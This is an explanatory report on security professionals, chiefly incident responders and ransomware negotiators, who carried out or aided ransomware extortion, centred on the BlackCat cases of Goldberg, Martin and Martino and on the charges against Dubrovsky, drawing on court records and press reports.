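# Security professionals at legitimate firms who turned to cybercrime

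## Security roles, and what counts as turning to crime

Organisations pay security professionals to keep intruders out of their computer systems, investigate when someone gets in, and repair the damage. Much of this work puts the professional in a position to do harm. Someone who investigates a break-in can usually read the victim's files, and someone who tests a network's defences has to know how to get past them. Some security professionals have turned to crime by breaking into companies, extorting them, helping others to extort them, or stealing from their own employers.

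Several of the recent cases involve ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that they can't be opened without a key the attackers hold. The attackers often copy the files first and also threaten to publish them. Banks and other financial institutions report suspected ransom payments to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) reports 4,194 incidents and more than $2.1 billion in payments over the three years. That sum includes some attempted payments and excludes unreported ones. The median payment in 2024 was about $155,000.

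### How ransomware groups divide the work

Most large ransomware operations are partnerships between a core group of developers and outsiders called affiliates. The developers write the software and run the websites where victims read the demand and negotiate. The affiliates choose the victims, break in and install the software, and the two sides share any ransom. BlackCat, also known as ALPHV, worked this way and took about $395 million in the period FinCEN studied, more than any other group. US authorities disrupted it in December 2023, but it kept operating. According to American Banker's *Ransomware victims got played by their own negotiators*, it shut down in early 2024, after its operators disappeared with the ransom from an attack on the company Change Healthcare.

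The Justice Department's April 2026 announcement, *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware*, describes a ransom of roughly $1.2 million obtained by three BlackCat affiliates who all worked in cybersecurity. BlackCat's administrators took 20%, or about $240,000, which left about $960,000 for the affiliates. If the three split that equally, each got about $320,000.

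Affiliates' terms vary by group. In *Showing the Receipts*, Cable, Gray and McCoy (2024) traced ransom payments, mostly from before 2023, on the public Bitcoin ledger. LockBit affiliates typically kept 80% or more of a ransom, while NetWalker affiliates kept between 50% and 95%. Affiliates tended to keep a larger share of larger ransoms. Affiliates who dislike their terms can change groups. According to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026*, a Qilin affiliate left over an unpaid commission of about $48,000 and founded a rival, The Gentlemen, which was the third-largest operation in the world by early 2026. Qilin still listed 1,496 victims in a year, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Qilin Dominates Ransomware Market Amid Growing Cybercrime Consolidation* names high payouts as one of its attractions for affiliates.

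This arrangement matters for security professionals because many of them already have the skills an affiliate needs. Their jobs require them to be able to get into a company's network, move around inside it and find the valuable data. An affiliate doesn't need to write malware or run any infrastructure.

### What each role does in an attack, and what it receives

A company usually learns of a ransomware attack from a note on a screen, files with strange new extensions, or slow systems. If it has cyber insurance, it calls a hotline. Woods and Böhme (2021), in *How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response*, interviewed 29 people in the business and found that the hotline operator, which in the United States tends to be an outside law firm, recommends specialists from a list the insurer has already approved. Most victims follow the recommendation and soon let in people they may never have dealt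 with before.

Incident responders confirm that an incident has happened, collect and analyse the evidence, limit the damage, find the root cause and restore operations, according to *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards agency NIST. Some responders are on the victim's own staff and others come from outside firms. Recovery often takes weeks or months, so they can have access to the victim's systems for a long time. Outside providers often have "privileged access", meaning more control than an ordinary user has, and may see the client's sensitive data. They also learn which weakness let the attackers in. Nelson and colleagues advise clients to plan for the possibility of a malicious insider at the provider.

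Recovery firms restore a client's data by rebuilding machines, restoring backups, or applying a decryption key if someone has obtained one. The same company may also handle incident response. Recovery firms receive access to the damaged systems and their contents, and sometimes they also handle the ransom, which the client may not know. The American Prospect, recounting a 2019 ProPublica investigation, describes response firms that charged substantial fees on top of ransoms and sometimes arranged payment without the client's consent. Their negotiators had direct relationships with hackers. A client whose files are restored has little way to tell whether the firm recovered them through technical skill or paid the ransom and charged a markup.

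If the victim considers paying, it often brings in a ransomware negotiator. The negotiator contacts the attackers, usually through a website they provide on the anonymous network Tor, finds out what they have taken and what they want, and tries to bring the price down. Negotiators routinely stall, and the talks can last from a couple of hours to three months. If the client decides to pay, the negotiator may also buy the cryptocurrency and send it. CyberScoop's *The thin line between saving a company and funding a crime* reports that CrowdStrike and Mandiant, two of the best-known response firms, don't negotiate for clients at all, while Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 negotiates but won't make the payment.

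Negotiators may have no special access to the network, but they are in regular contact with criminals and know the facts those criminals would most like to learn. American Banker mentions two, the limit on the client's insurance policy and the client's internal bargaining position. Research on how ransoms are set suggests why this information is worth money. In *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025) studied 481 attacks on organisations, using records from police and an incident response firm, along with 237 negotiation transcripts. They report that attackers guess a victim's willingness to pay from the tone and urgency of its messages, and that victims with fully recoverable backups were much less likely to pay. A negotiator who knows the state of the backups and the most the client will spend could tell attackers what they would otherwise have to guess.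 Meurs and colleagues found no evidence that having insurance makes victims more likely to pay, but that is a separate question from how much attackers would demand if they knew the exact limit.

Negotiators' pay can create a conflict of interest even when nobody breaks the law. Some charge a flat or hourly fee. Others take a percentage of the reduction they achieve, and some take a percentage of the ransom itself, so they earn more when the ransom is higher. The ransomware researcher Jon DiMaggio told CyberScoop that no recognised body certifies negotiators or holds them to account.

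Penetration testers and vulnerability researchers work mostly outside emergencies. A penetration tester attacks a system with its owner's permission and reports the weaknesses. The test may come before any incident, or afterwards to check that the repair worked. The job gives the tester constant practice in breaking in, a set of attack tools, and a list of each client's weak points.

Vulnerability researchers look for flaws in software and devices, often without a client. To show that a flaw is real, they may develop an exploit, which is code or a technique that uses the flaw to gain access or control. Until the maker issues a fix and users install it, an unpublished exploit can work against almost anyone who runs the product, so it is valuable to steal and to sell. Ordinary extortion usually doesn't require one, though. According to industry reports cited by Meurs and colleagues, most ransomware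 incidents begin with stolen login details.

### Which cases count

This report covers people who worked in security for a real business, as employees, contractors or owners, and who were charged with or convicted of intrusion, extortion, theft or closely related fraud. The victim may be a client, the person's own employer or a stranger.

A penetration tester may type the same commands as a criminal hacker, but the owner's consent makes authorised testing lawful. Testers customarily get that consent in writing before they start. A job title does not replace the owner's consent. The criminal group FIN7, which stole millions of payment card numbers, called one of its hackers a "pen tester", according to the Justice Department's *Member of Hacking Group Sentenced for Scheme*.

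Good-faith research is harder to distinguish from crime, because the researcher may not have anyone's permission. The Justice Department's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, from 2022, tells federal prosecutors not to charge such research under the main US hacking statute. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use what they learn primarily to make that kind of product or its users safer. The policy leaves room to argue about motive in some cases, but finding flaws in order to extort the owners clearly fails this test, even if the finder calls it research.

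Criminals also create companies solely as cover, and the hacking group FIN7 ran at least two. The Justice Department's *High-level organizer of notorious hacking group FIN7 sentenced to ten years* describes one of them, Combi Security, which had a phony website and no legitimate customers. Fedir Hladyr, whom a US court sentenced in 2021, joined FIN7 through Combi and admitted that he quickly realised the company was a front.

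The later company, Bastion Secure, advertised for programmers and system administrators on Russian job sites. The Record's *Cybercrime gang sets up fake company to hire security experts* describes an applicant who went through its hiring process on behalf of the research firm Gemini Advisory. After an interview and some practice tasks, the applicant received a "real" assignment to get into a supposed client's network using only tools that security software would miss, and to look for backups and file storage. No document from the client authorised any of it. Gemini's explanation was that the ruse saved money. A security specialist in Russia earned roughly $800 to $1,200 a month, whereas a criminal hacker would expect a cut of the ransom.

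Some of the people such companies hired may have believed that the work was legal. These companies still fall outside the subject because they had no legitimate business. A check on a company should expose one that, like these, has no genuine customers.

### Charge, plea and conviction

The legal status of each case determines how much anyone can safely say about it. Most of the cases are American, and the terms below are the ones US federal courts use.

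A charge is a formal accusation. In most serious cases, prosecutors take their evidence to a grand jury of 16 to 23 citizens, at least 12 of whom must find probable cause before it can issue an indictment. Neither the accused nor a defence lawyer is present, according to a U.S. Courts guide for journalists. Prosecutors can also file charges without a grand jury, in a document called an information. Both documents set out what the government intends to prove, before the defence has had a chance to answer.

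A plea is the defendant's response to the charge. A defendant who pleads guilty typically signs a statement of facts describing what they admit to doing, and a judge must be satisfied that the plea is voluntary before accepting it. A conviction follows from either an accepted guilty plea or a guilty verdict at trial, where the government must prove its case "beyond a reasonable doubt", according to the U.S. Courts' *Criminal Cases*. Until then, the law presumes the defendant innocent.

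About nine in ten federal defendants plead guilty, so few insider cases produce a trial at which employers and colleagues testify about what they noticed. Much of the detail about how insiders worked comes instead from statements that prosecutors and defendants agreed on. Investigations that have led to no charge are even weaker evidence. Most are confidential, and a press report that someone is under investigation does not establish what that person did.

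### Three kinds of check

A client that lets a security firm into its systems can check three different things.

Firm-level vetting means checking that an organisation is genuine and suitable, and then trusting the staff it admits. Insurers' approved lists are an example. Woods and Böhme collected the lists of 24 insurers, which named 151 different firms, and found that getting onto one could be slow. One firm exchanged documents with an insurer for over a year before giving up. The conditions they report concern hourly rates, smooth cooperation with other firms and quality of service, and an insurer punishes poor work by sending the firm no more work. An insurer learns about the company this way, but little about the particular responder the company sends.

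Individual vetting means checking the identity, history or conduct of each person who receives access. It is usually done through screening before employment, which Nelson and colleagues list among the personnel practices that should take account of security risk. Employers generally screen each person once, which may be years before anything goes wrong.

Use monitoring means checking what people do with their access after they receive it. DiMaggio wants negotiators' communications recorded so that someone else can audit them. Steve Elovitz of Unit 42 disagrees, at least about the talks themselves. He argues that a negotiator has to build some trust with the attackers and that close scrutiny "could inhibit the good guys more than the bad". He is more open to scrutiny of the payments.

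AI developers face the same choice when they give security firms access to models with fewer restrictions on hacking work. They can vet the firm, vet each person who will use the model, monitor what those people do with it, or combine the three.

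## Incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks

Ryan Goldberg, Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino were the three BlackCat affiliates who shared a ransom of roughly $1.2 million. When they attacked companies in 2023, all three had jobs helping victims of ransomware attacks. Goldberg, who lived in Georgia, was an incident response manager at Sygnia, a multinational cybersecurity company. Martin, in Texas, and Martino, in Florida, were ransomware negotiators at DigitalMint, a Chicago firm. All three have pleaded guilty to conspiring to extort businesses, and a federal court in Florida has sentenced them to prison.

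Two court documents contain much of the detail. One is the October 2025 indictment of Goldberg and Martin, which Frank on Fraud's *Ransomware's Inside Job* (2025) reproduces in full. The other is Martino's *Factual Proffer* (2026), filed in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. It states the facts that Martino and the prosecutors agreed on when he pleaded guilty. The documents differ in a couple of places. The proffer is generally the better evidence because a defendant accepted it, but Goldberg and Martin were not parties to it.

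### How the three divided the work

According to the proffer, the three men began carrying out ransomware attacks in or around 2022, but the document describes no attack from that year. All the attacks it describes used BlackCat. Martino obtained affiliate access to BlackCat in May 2023 and shared it with the other two. They agreed to attack companies together and split the proceeds among themselves and BlackCat's administrator.

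American Banker reports that Goldberg got into the victims' networks, Martin stole the data and encrypted the systems, and Martino negotiated and laundered the money.

Victims negotiated ransoms with their attackers in a live chat on BlackCat's website, so Martino was doing much the same work as at DigitalMint, but for the attackers. Martin's part had less to do with his job at DigitalMint, which was to talk to attackers. He did the technical work of stealing and encrypting data. An employer that judged his risk by his job title would probably have missed this.

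### The five companies they attacked

The group attacked five companies between May and November 2023. Only one paid, according to the proffer. The indictment lists the companies' locations and most of the ransom demands.

| Company | Month in 2023 | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device company, Tampa, Florida | May | About $10 million (indictment) or $1.38 million (proffer) | Paid about $1.27 million |
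| Pharmaceutical company, Maryland | May | Amount not stated | Did not pay |
| Doctor's office, California | July (indictment) or June (proffer) | $5 million | Did not pay |
| Engineering company, California | October | $1 million | Did not pay |
| Drone manufacturer, Virginia | November | $300,000 | Did not pay |

The medical device company negotiated the ransom down by about 87% if the group asked for $10 million, but by only 8% if it asked for $1.38 million. Both demands could be correctly reported if the group opened at $10 million and later dropped to $1.38 million, but neither document describes this.

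The payment itself is less in doubt. The indictment lists it as cryptocurrency worth $1,274,781.23 at the time. BlackCat's 20% share comes to about $254,956, leaving about $1,019,825 for the three men. If they split that equally, each received about $339,942, a little more than the Justice Department's rounded figure implies.

Accounts of what each man received differ. CyberScoop's *Former incident responders plead guilty to ransomware attack spree* reports that Goldberg and Martin each had to forfeit $342,000 under their plea agreements. Breached Company's *Case Closed* (2025) gives the sum as $324,123.26, so one of them may have swapped two digits. Goldberg told the FBI that his share was $200,000, well below an equal third. He may have understated it, or the split may have been unequal.

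In their plea agreements, Goldberg and Martin accepted that their crimes had caused losses of more than $9.5 million, over seven times the one ransom they collected. At the medical device company, some employees couldn't work because their devices couldn't reach the data and applications they needed, according to Breached Company's *The Shocking Case That's Rocking the Cybersecurity Industry*, which summarises an FBI affidavit. The companies that refused to pay also suffered damage, and none received a decryption key. After the attack on the doctor's office, stolen photos of patients appeared on BlackCat's leak site, according to The Record's *Ransomware responders plead guilty to using ALPHV in attacks on US organizations*.

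Martino also gave BlackCat confidential information about five other companies, all DigitalMint clients, while he was negotiating for those clients, and all five paid. The proffer attributes the attacks on them to "a BlackCat affiliate", whereas it names the three men as the attackers of the five companies above.

Several reports confuse the two groups of victims. When Martino surrendered in March 2026, The Record wrote that the three men had failed to extort "the other nine victims", although five of those nine had paid large ransoms. CyberScoop described Martino as both the criminal behind the attacks on his clients and their negotiator. The mistake may have started with the charging document. The Insurer's *DigitalMint negotiator charged with running BlackCat attacks and corrupting negotiations* describes the document as alleging that Martino conspired to break into victims' networks and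 that five of those victims then hired DigitalMint. The proffer is more reliable because it came later and treats each victim separately.

### The investigation and Goldberg's flight

The FBI seems to have reached Martino first. Unnamed sources told The Insurer that a broader law enforcement action had first exposed his suspected collusion with BlackCat. The FBI seized cryptocurrency at his home on 3 April 2025.

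Goldberg later said that Martin then contacted him, "freaking out" about the raid. Goldberg's activities over the next ten weeks are unclear, but he was still in the country on 17 June, when he agreed to a recorded interview with the FBI. According to Breached Company's summary of the affidavit, he first denied any part in ransomware attacks and then confessed. He told the agents that a co-conspirator, whom prosecutors later identified as Martino, had recruited him to "try and ransom some companies". He said the attack on the medical device company had succeeded and acknowledged that attacks on others had failed. He also said the group had moved the ransom through a mixing service, which pools many people's cryptocurrency to obscure its origin, and then through several wallets.

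Goldberg gave debt as his motive, according to CyberScoop's *Prosecutors allege incident response pros used ALPHV/BlackCat to commit string of ransomware attacks*. He also said he was afraid of spending the rest of his life in federal prison. Debt is the only motive that any of the three is reported to have given. Goldberg had just admitted to serious crimes and had reason to present himself sympathetically, but debt is an ordinary explanation and nothing in the case contradicts it.

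The devices the FBI seized from Goldberg on the day of the interview held evidence independent of his statements. On 4 May 2023, about six days before the attack on the pharmaceutical company, he searched the web for the company's name. The next day he searched for Martino's name together with "doj.gov", the Justice Department's web address. The affidavit's summary doesn't explain the second search, but he may have been checking whether his partner was already in trouble with the law.

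The FBI did not arrest Goldberg after he confessed. On 25 June he bought tickets to Paris, and two days later he and his wife flew there from Atlanta, one way. They stayed in Europe until 21 September. He then took a direct flight from Amsterdam to Mexico City, where the authorities arrested him on landing and deported him to the United States. The FBI says that it tracked him through ten countries. (A form attached to the indictment dates his custody to September 2023, which must be a slip for 2025, since he was free when the FBI interviewed him. Breached Company repeats the wrong year.)

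### Indictment, pleas and sentences

The grand jury indicted Goldberg and Martin on 2 October 2025. It charged each of them with conspiracy to interfere with interstate commerce by extortion, with the extortion itself, and with intentional damage to a protected computer. The last two counts concerned only the medical device company. The maximum penalties added up to 50 years in prison.

The indictment dates the conspiracy from May 2023 to April 2025 but lists no attack after November 2023. Some writers have taken the end date to suggest that there were further victims, but it may instead reflect the FBI's raid on Martino's home that month. A stronger hint of unknown victims is the proffer's statement that the attacks began around 2022, before the indictment's start date.

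Officers arrested Martin on 14 October. He pleaded not guilty, and the court released him ten days later on a $400,000 bond, barring him from working in cybersecurity before trial. Goldberg stayed in custody because he had already fled once. The indictment referred to Martino only as "Co-Conspirator 1", and prosecutors did not charge him publicly until March 2026.

Goldberg and Martin soon changed course. Bloomberg Law's *Cybersecurity Staff Plead Guilty for Moonlighting as Hackers* (2025) reported at the time that both pleaded guilty to the conspiracy count on 18 December. The government agreed to drop the other two counts, which cut the maximum sentence to 20 years. It also promised to recommend lower sentences if the men disclosed everything about their offences and committed no further crimes. The Justice Department's *Two Americans Plead Guilty to Targeting Multiple U.S. Victims Using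 ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware* announced at the end of December that the court had accepted the pleas, so some accounts date them too late.

Judge K. Michael Moore sentenced each man to 48 months in prison, almost certainly on 30 April 2026. The Justice Department announced that day that the two had been "sentenced today", as did the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Florida, in *Two Men Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. The Record had reported in March that the hearing would take place on that date. *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*, which the department released ten weeks after those announcements, gives the date in passing as 1 May, but announcements made on the day are better evidence.

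CyberScoop's *Former incident responders sentenced to 4 years in prison* points out that Goldberg and Martin received identical sentences even though Goldberg had fled and Martin had not. In July 2026, Martino received 70 months for the attacks and for betraying his clients.

In a sentencing memo quoted by American Banker, prosecutors argued that the harm went beyond the five companies. They called incident responders "members of a small community of specialists" whom victims, employers and the public trust to protect them from such attacks. They wrote that crimes like these make victims less willing to hire experts. That is plausible, but prosecutors wrote the memo to argue for punishment, and the quoted passages include no evidence that any victim has gone without help.

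### What the employers said

Sygnia confirmed that Goldberg had worked there and said it fired him immediately when it learned of the situation. Its chief executive, Guy Segal, declined to comment further because of the FBI's investigation, according to Dataconomy's *DOJ indicts DigitalMint and Sygnia employees for orchestrating ransomware attacks* (2025). The company also told The Record that it was not a target of the investigation and was working closely with the FBI. Sygnia has therefore not publicly explained how one of its managers could attack companies for months without anyone at the firm noticing, or what, if anything, it changed afterwards.

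DigitalMint condemned Martin's actions and said that he had acted without the company's knowledge, permission or involvement. In November 2025 it stated that the charged conduct took place outside its own systems, that the men had not accessed or compromised client data in the process, and that nobody potentially involved had worked there in more than four months. It had told some customers about the charges the week before, according to a document that Bloomberg News saw and Claims Journal (2025) described. The assurance about client data covered only the attacks in the indictment. When it gave that assurance, DigitalMint had known for months that the Justice Department was investigating Martino, who later admitted to giving away clients' secrets in a separate scheme.

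Prosecutors have not accused either company of knowing about the crimes or taking part in them. Both companies say they acted once federal authorities alerted them, which suggests that neither had discovered the crimes itself. The last attack took place in November 2023, and the FBI did not go to Martino's home until 17 months later.

DigitalMint has since tightened its controls. The Record's *Cyber incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks given 4-year sentences* reports that its negotiators must now work on cloud platforms that log their work and allow audits, that a founder oversees every negotiation, and that the company gives negotiators' details to the Department of Homeland Security. The logs and the founder's oversight might catch a negotiator who misuses a client's case, but they would not reveal an employee who attacks unrelated companies in his own time, using a criminal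 group's software and none of his employer's systems.

### What required the job, and what required only skill

Prosecutors did not settle whether these men abused their positions or only their skills. The US Attorney in Miami, Jason Reding Quiñones, said they had used "trusted access and technical skill". According to the plea agreements, they "abused a position of public or private trust, or used a special skill", which could mean either. When the Justice Department explained why the men's careers mattered, it cited their special skills and experience in securing computers but not any access their employers had given them.

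A job at a response firm could have helped the attackers most in choosing victims, because responders learn which companies have weak defences and how much they can afford to pay. Yet neither the indictment nor the proffer describes any of the five companies as a client of Sygnia or DigitalMint, although the proffer does identify the five victims whom Martino betrayed as clients. The only evidence of how the group researched a target is Goldberg's web search for the pharmaceutical company, which anyone could have made. After the pleas, the FBI advised businesses to exercise due diligence when hiring ransomware responders. This is sensible advice, but it would probably not have protected the five companies the group attacked, because nothing suggests that they had hired their attackers.

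The break-ins, data theft and encryption required skills that many people who have never worked for a response firm also have, including system administrators and penetration testers. Martin may not have needed his job to get started. According to the Justice Department's July release, he became Martino's coworker only "after the conspiracy began". The release doesn't give the date or make clear whether Martin had joined the conspiracy by then. If he had, DigitalMint hired someone already involved in ransomware.

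Four of the five companies paid nothing, even though Martino knew from his work as a negotiator how victims stall and what they say when they can't pay. His five clients, about whom he had inside information, paid about $75 million in total. The comparison is rough, because other affiliates attacked the clients, who may also have been richer or more desperate. Still, it suggests that knowing a particular victim's limits helped an extortionist far more than general negotiating experience did.

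DigitalMint's negotiators sometimes arranged cryptocurrency payments, so Martino would have known how ransoms are transferred. But anyone could use mixing services to launder cryptocurrency, and his methods did not stop the FBI from finding and seizing a large amount of it at his home.

A respectable job may also have provided some cover. A negotiator has a good reason to visit BlackCat's website and talk to its members. In May 2024, six months after the group's last known attack, Martin spoke at a technology law conference in Austin about how he negotiated ransoms for companies.

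The job may have mattered most for getting the affiliate account. According to the indictment, BlackCat's developers recruited and vetted affiliates before giving them the software, so a newcomer had to win their confidence. Martino had dealt with BlackCat's members through his work. The proffer dates his first secret messages with them to April 2023 and his affiliate access to the following month, but it doesn't explain how he got that access. The timing suggests that he got it through his contacts, though he may not have needed them. A specialist interviewed for Information Age's *The cyber professionals moonlighting as hackers* said that BlackCat, unlike most such groups, was happy to work with English speakers, so an American with the right skills but no job in the industry might also have been accepted.

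## Negotiators accused or convicted of helping extortionists

While negotiating for five DigitalMint clients, Martino told BlackCat how much their insurance would cover and how they planned to bargain, and the attackers paid him for it. Neither the clients nor his employer knew, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Man Working as a Ransomware Negotiator Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy*. The clients paid their ransoms between April and September 2023.

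The FBI has since arrested a second negotiator, Edward Dubrovsky of Canada. His case is at a much earlier stage, and no court has convicted him.

### Two chats with the same attackers

Martino talked to BlackCat in the ordinary negotiation chat, which DigitalMint and the client could read. He also used a private channel inside BlackCat's own platform, according to American Banker. DigitalMint says the government's filings describe his secret channels as open only to him and to BlackCat's negotiators and affiliates.

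Most of the published messages come from the case of a hospitality company in September 2023. CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months* quotes from both chats. In the visible chat, Martino told the attackers that the company was losing money and that its loans would renew that year at double the interest rate. He offered $1 million and called it "a very serious offer".

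In the private channel, he told a BlackCat member that the company's insurer was approving only small amounts. He advised the attackers to "keep denying our offers" and promised to tell them the most the client would pay once he found out. BlackCat turned down the $1 million. In the visible chat, it told the company to save the money for the lawsuits it would face after a leak, and to contact its insurer. "We know how much you can pay," it added. The company eventually paid almost $16.5 million for a decryption tool and a promise not to publish its data.

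That is more than sixteen times the first offer, but the difference doesn't measure the damage Martino did, because honest negotiators also open low and expect to go higher. The leak's cost to this company can't be known, since nobody can observe what it would have paid with a loyal negotiator.

Martino didn't yet know the client's maximum when he sent the private message, but he could still tell BlackCat that the low offers reflected the insurer's caution and that it was worth holding out. Each refusal would then pressure the client and its insurer to approve more. The client would naturally ask Martino, who was working for BlackCat, whether to raise the offer.

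Someone reading only the visible chat would have had little reason to suspect him. Pleading poverty is an ordinary bargaining tactic. The attackers' remark about insurance might have worried the client, but criminals who have copied a company's files may well find its insurance policy among them.

It isn't clear how one negotiator came to handle all five cases. DigitalMint declined to describe how the clients hired it or why it assigned them to Martino, according to CyberScoop's *Feds say another DigitalMint negotiator ran ransomware attacks*. The company pointed out that the charging documents don't allege that he brought the clients in. He may not have needed to, since BlackCat was one of the largest ransomware groups and a negotiation firm would have worked with many of its victims.

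### What the five clients paid

American Banker lists the payments, using the facts Martino agreed with prosecutors.

| DigitalMint client | Ransom paid | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | $26.79 million | 36% |
| Financial services company | $25.66 million | 34% |
| Hospitality company | $16.48 million | 22% |
| Retail company | $6.1 million | 8% |
| Medical company | $213,000 | 0.3% |
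| Total | About $75.25 million | |

CyberScoop rounds the total up to $75.3 million. The nonprofit and the financial services company each paid more than the $22 million that Change Healthcare paid in 2024, after an attack that led to the largest health care data breach on record. The five payments total about 19% of the $395 million that FinCEN recorded for BlackCat over three years. Even the medical company paid more than the 2024 median of about $155,000. Together the clients paid almost sixty times as much as the one company that Martino and his partners themselves successfully extorted, though he received only part of the money in both cases.

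### What a client's limit is worth to an extortionist

A made-up example shows why criminals would pay for this information. Suppose the most a client is willing to pay is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $20 million. The criminal makes one demand. The client pays it if it is no higher than that maximum, and otherwise pays nothing.

A criminal who doesn't know the maximum has to trade the size of the demand against the chance of getting it. If the demand is *d* million dollars, the chance that the client can meet it is 1 − *d*/20, so the average takings are

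*d* × (1 − *d*/20).

A demand of $5 million succeeds 75% of the time and yields $3.75 million on average. A demand of $15 million succeeds 25% of the time and also yields $3.75 million. The best choice is $10 million, which succeeds half the time and yields $5 million on average.

A criminal who knows a client's maximum can demand that amount. Every client pays, and the average payment is the average maximum, $10 million. The leak is therefore worth $5 million per client on average, and the criminal could give the informant a large part of that and still make more than without the leak.

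Half of this gain comes from clients with a maximum above $10 million, who would have paid a blind extortionist $10 million and now pay $15 million on average. The other half comes from clients with a maximum below $10 million, who would have refused the blind demand and now pay $5 million on average. So an informant can help criminals by telling them to ask for less. This might be relevant to the medical company, which paid $213,000, far less than the other ransoms, though the published accounts don't explain why.

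A rough hint also helps the criminal. Suppose the informant reveals only whether a client's maximum is above or below $10 million. The criminal then demands $10 million from the richer clients, all of whom pay, and $5 million from the poorer ones, half of whom pay. The average payment per client rises from $5 million to $6.25 million. An insurance limit is a rough hint because a client may not want to use all of its cover or may add its own money.

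The example makes several assumptions:

- The criminal makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand and sticks to it.
- The client's maximum is fixed before the talks begin.
- The criminal knows the range of possible maximums but has no other information about the client.
- The informant tells the truth.

A leak would probably add less than the doubling in the example, because real attackers can read the accounts they have stolen and pick up clues from a victim's messages. But a real client's maximum can also change. The hospitality company's insurer approved only small amounts at first, and the company still ended up paying $16.48 million. The example leaves out the advantage criminals gain from an informant who can tell them that a limit will rise under pressure.

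### Martino's plea, sentence and seized assets

Martino pleaded guilty on 14 April 2026 to one count of conspiring to interfere with interstate commerce by extortion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. (American Banker gives the date as 20 April, when the department announced the plea.) He faced up to 20 years in prison. On 9 July the court sentenced him to 70 months.

In their sentencing memo, prosecutors called him a "double agent" and said he had acted out of greed, not in a moment of weakness. He helped BlackCat against one client after another for about five months, which supports their claim that this was not a momentary lapse. The department also said victims had described how their businesses were "nearly destroyed".

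The authorities seized nearly $9.2 million in cryptocurrency from 21 wallets that Martino controlled. They also took two houses in Florida, several vehicles, a food truck and a 29-foot fishing boat. He and his wife had bought the more expensive house for $1.791 million in February 2024, five months after the last of the five ransoms. CyberScoop estimated in March that the seized property was worth about $12 million. The Justice Department values it at $10 million, but its list omits the houses, which may explain the difference.

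Neither figure measures what BlackCat paid him. The seized cryptocurrency equals about 12% of the five clients' ransoms, but it may include his share of the medical device company's ransom, and cryptocurrency prices rose substantially between 2023 and the seizure. He may also have spent some of the proceeds, for example on the boat and the food truck.

The court scheduled a hearing for 17 September to decide how much restitution he owed. The press does not appear to have reported the result. The seized assets would cover only about 13% of what the five clients paid, so the clients are unlikely to recover most of their money from him. DigitalMint has not said directly whether it refunded their fees. In March it said it had "addressed any commercial matters directly with those parties", and in July it cited confidentiality.

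DigitalMint suspended Martino's access on 3 April 2025, when the Justice Department told the company about the investigation, and fired him the next day. The last client had paid about a year and a half earlier. The company says its controls, including background checks, met industry standards.

Martino's work history would have looked reassuring in a background check. He had worked in cybersecurity since at least 2015, including at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton and at TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency. Yet CyberScoop reports, citing court records, that he was already committing crimes when DigitalMint hired him in 2022. The Justice Department dates his conspiracy with BlackCat from April 2023, so any earlier crimes must have been separate, and little about them is public. DigitalMint has said it didn't know that Martino and Martin were involved in ransomware schemes before it hired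 them.

### The charges against Edward Dubrovsky

The FBI arrested Dubrovsky, 54, in Pennsylvania on 8 October 2026. He had been a senior executive at Cypfer, a Canadian firm that helps companies negotiate with ransomware groups, and had since become associated with CyberSteward, a Toronto firm in the same business. Otto (2026), in *Canadian cybersecurity executive arrested in federal extortion case*, calls him a founder of Cypfer. Cypfer disputes this and told the journalist Brian Krebs that Dubrovsky was a managing director who resigned in November 2025 (Krebs, 2026, *FBI Arrests Executive at Ransomware Negotiation Firm*).

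The arrest came during an investigation of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it. ShinyHunters typically gets into companies' cloud accounts with stolen passwords or by tricking employees. The FBI says the group extorted more than $70 million in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In September it broke into the FBI's recruitment website and took personal data on thousands of FBI employees, reportedly including medical and psychological records.

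Dubrovsky faces two conspiracy charges. One is for conspiring to threaten the confidentiality of information in order to extort money, an offence under federal computer fraud law. The other is for conspiring to commit extortion that affects interstate commerce, the kind of offence to which Martino pleaded guilty. To convict someone of conspiracy, prosecutors must prove that the person knowingly joined an agreement to commit the crime, but not that the person broke into a computer or wrote a threat.

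The court sealed the complaint against Dubrovsky, so the allegations are not yet public. The open records spelled his surname "Dobrovsky" or "Dobrosky" and gave no age, profession or employer, according to Satter and Vicens's Reuters report, *Canadian ransomware negotiator arrested amid FBI hacker crackdown*. But a person briefed on the matter told Reuters that the defendant was the Canadian executive. Prison records separately listed a 54-year-old Edward Dubrovsky at a federal detention centre in Philadelphia.

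Dubrovsky's connection to ShinyHunters is also indirect, though hard to doubt. FBI director Kash Patel announced the arrest of a "suspected co-conspirator" of the group without naming the person. When Reuters and CyberScoop asked about Dubrovsky, the FBI referred them to that announcement. The court then moved his case to the Eastern District of Texas, where Krebs's sources say the FBI has centred its ShinyHunters investigation.

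*Feds Suspect Ransom Negotiator Ran ShinyHunters Extortion Site* (Krebs, 2026) attributes the most serious claims about his conduct to an anonymous source close to the investigation. Dutch police had arrested a ShinyHunters suspect, Pepijn van der Stap, in September while he was logged in to the messaging app Signal, which let them read his recent messages. According to the source, these showed frequent conversations with Dubrovsky and with at least one executive at an American consulting firm. The source said both often knew about new victims before the victims did. Dubrovsky also allegedly knew that ShinyHunters had stolen the FBI's data and did not tell the bureau before the group made its threat public.

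If accurate, this would be damaging but not enough to prove the charges. Someone can know about a theft without having agreed to help extort the victim. Criminals might tell a negotiator about a new victim to show off, or because they hope the negotiator will persuade the victim to negotiate. The negotiator might want the early news to win a client. That would be a serious conflict of interest and, depending on what the two sides promised each other, could amount to conspiracy. The wording of the messages would matter a great deal, but they aren't public.

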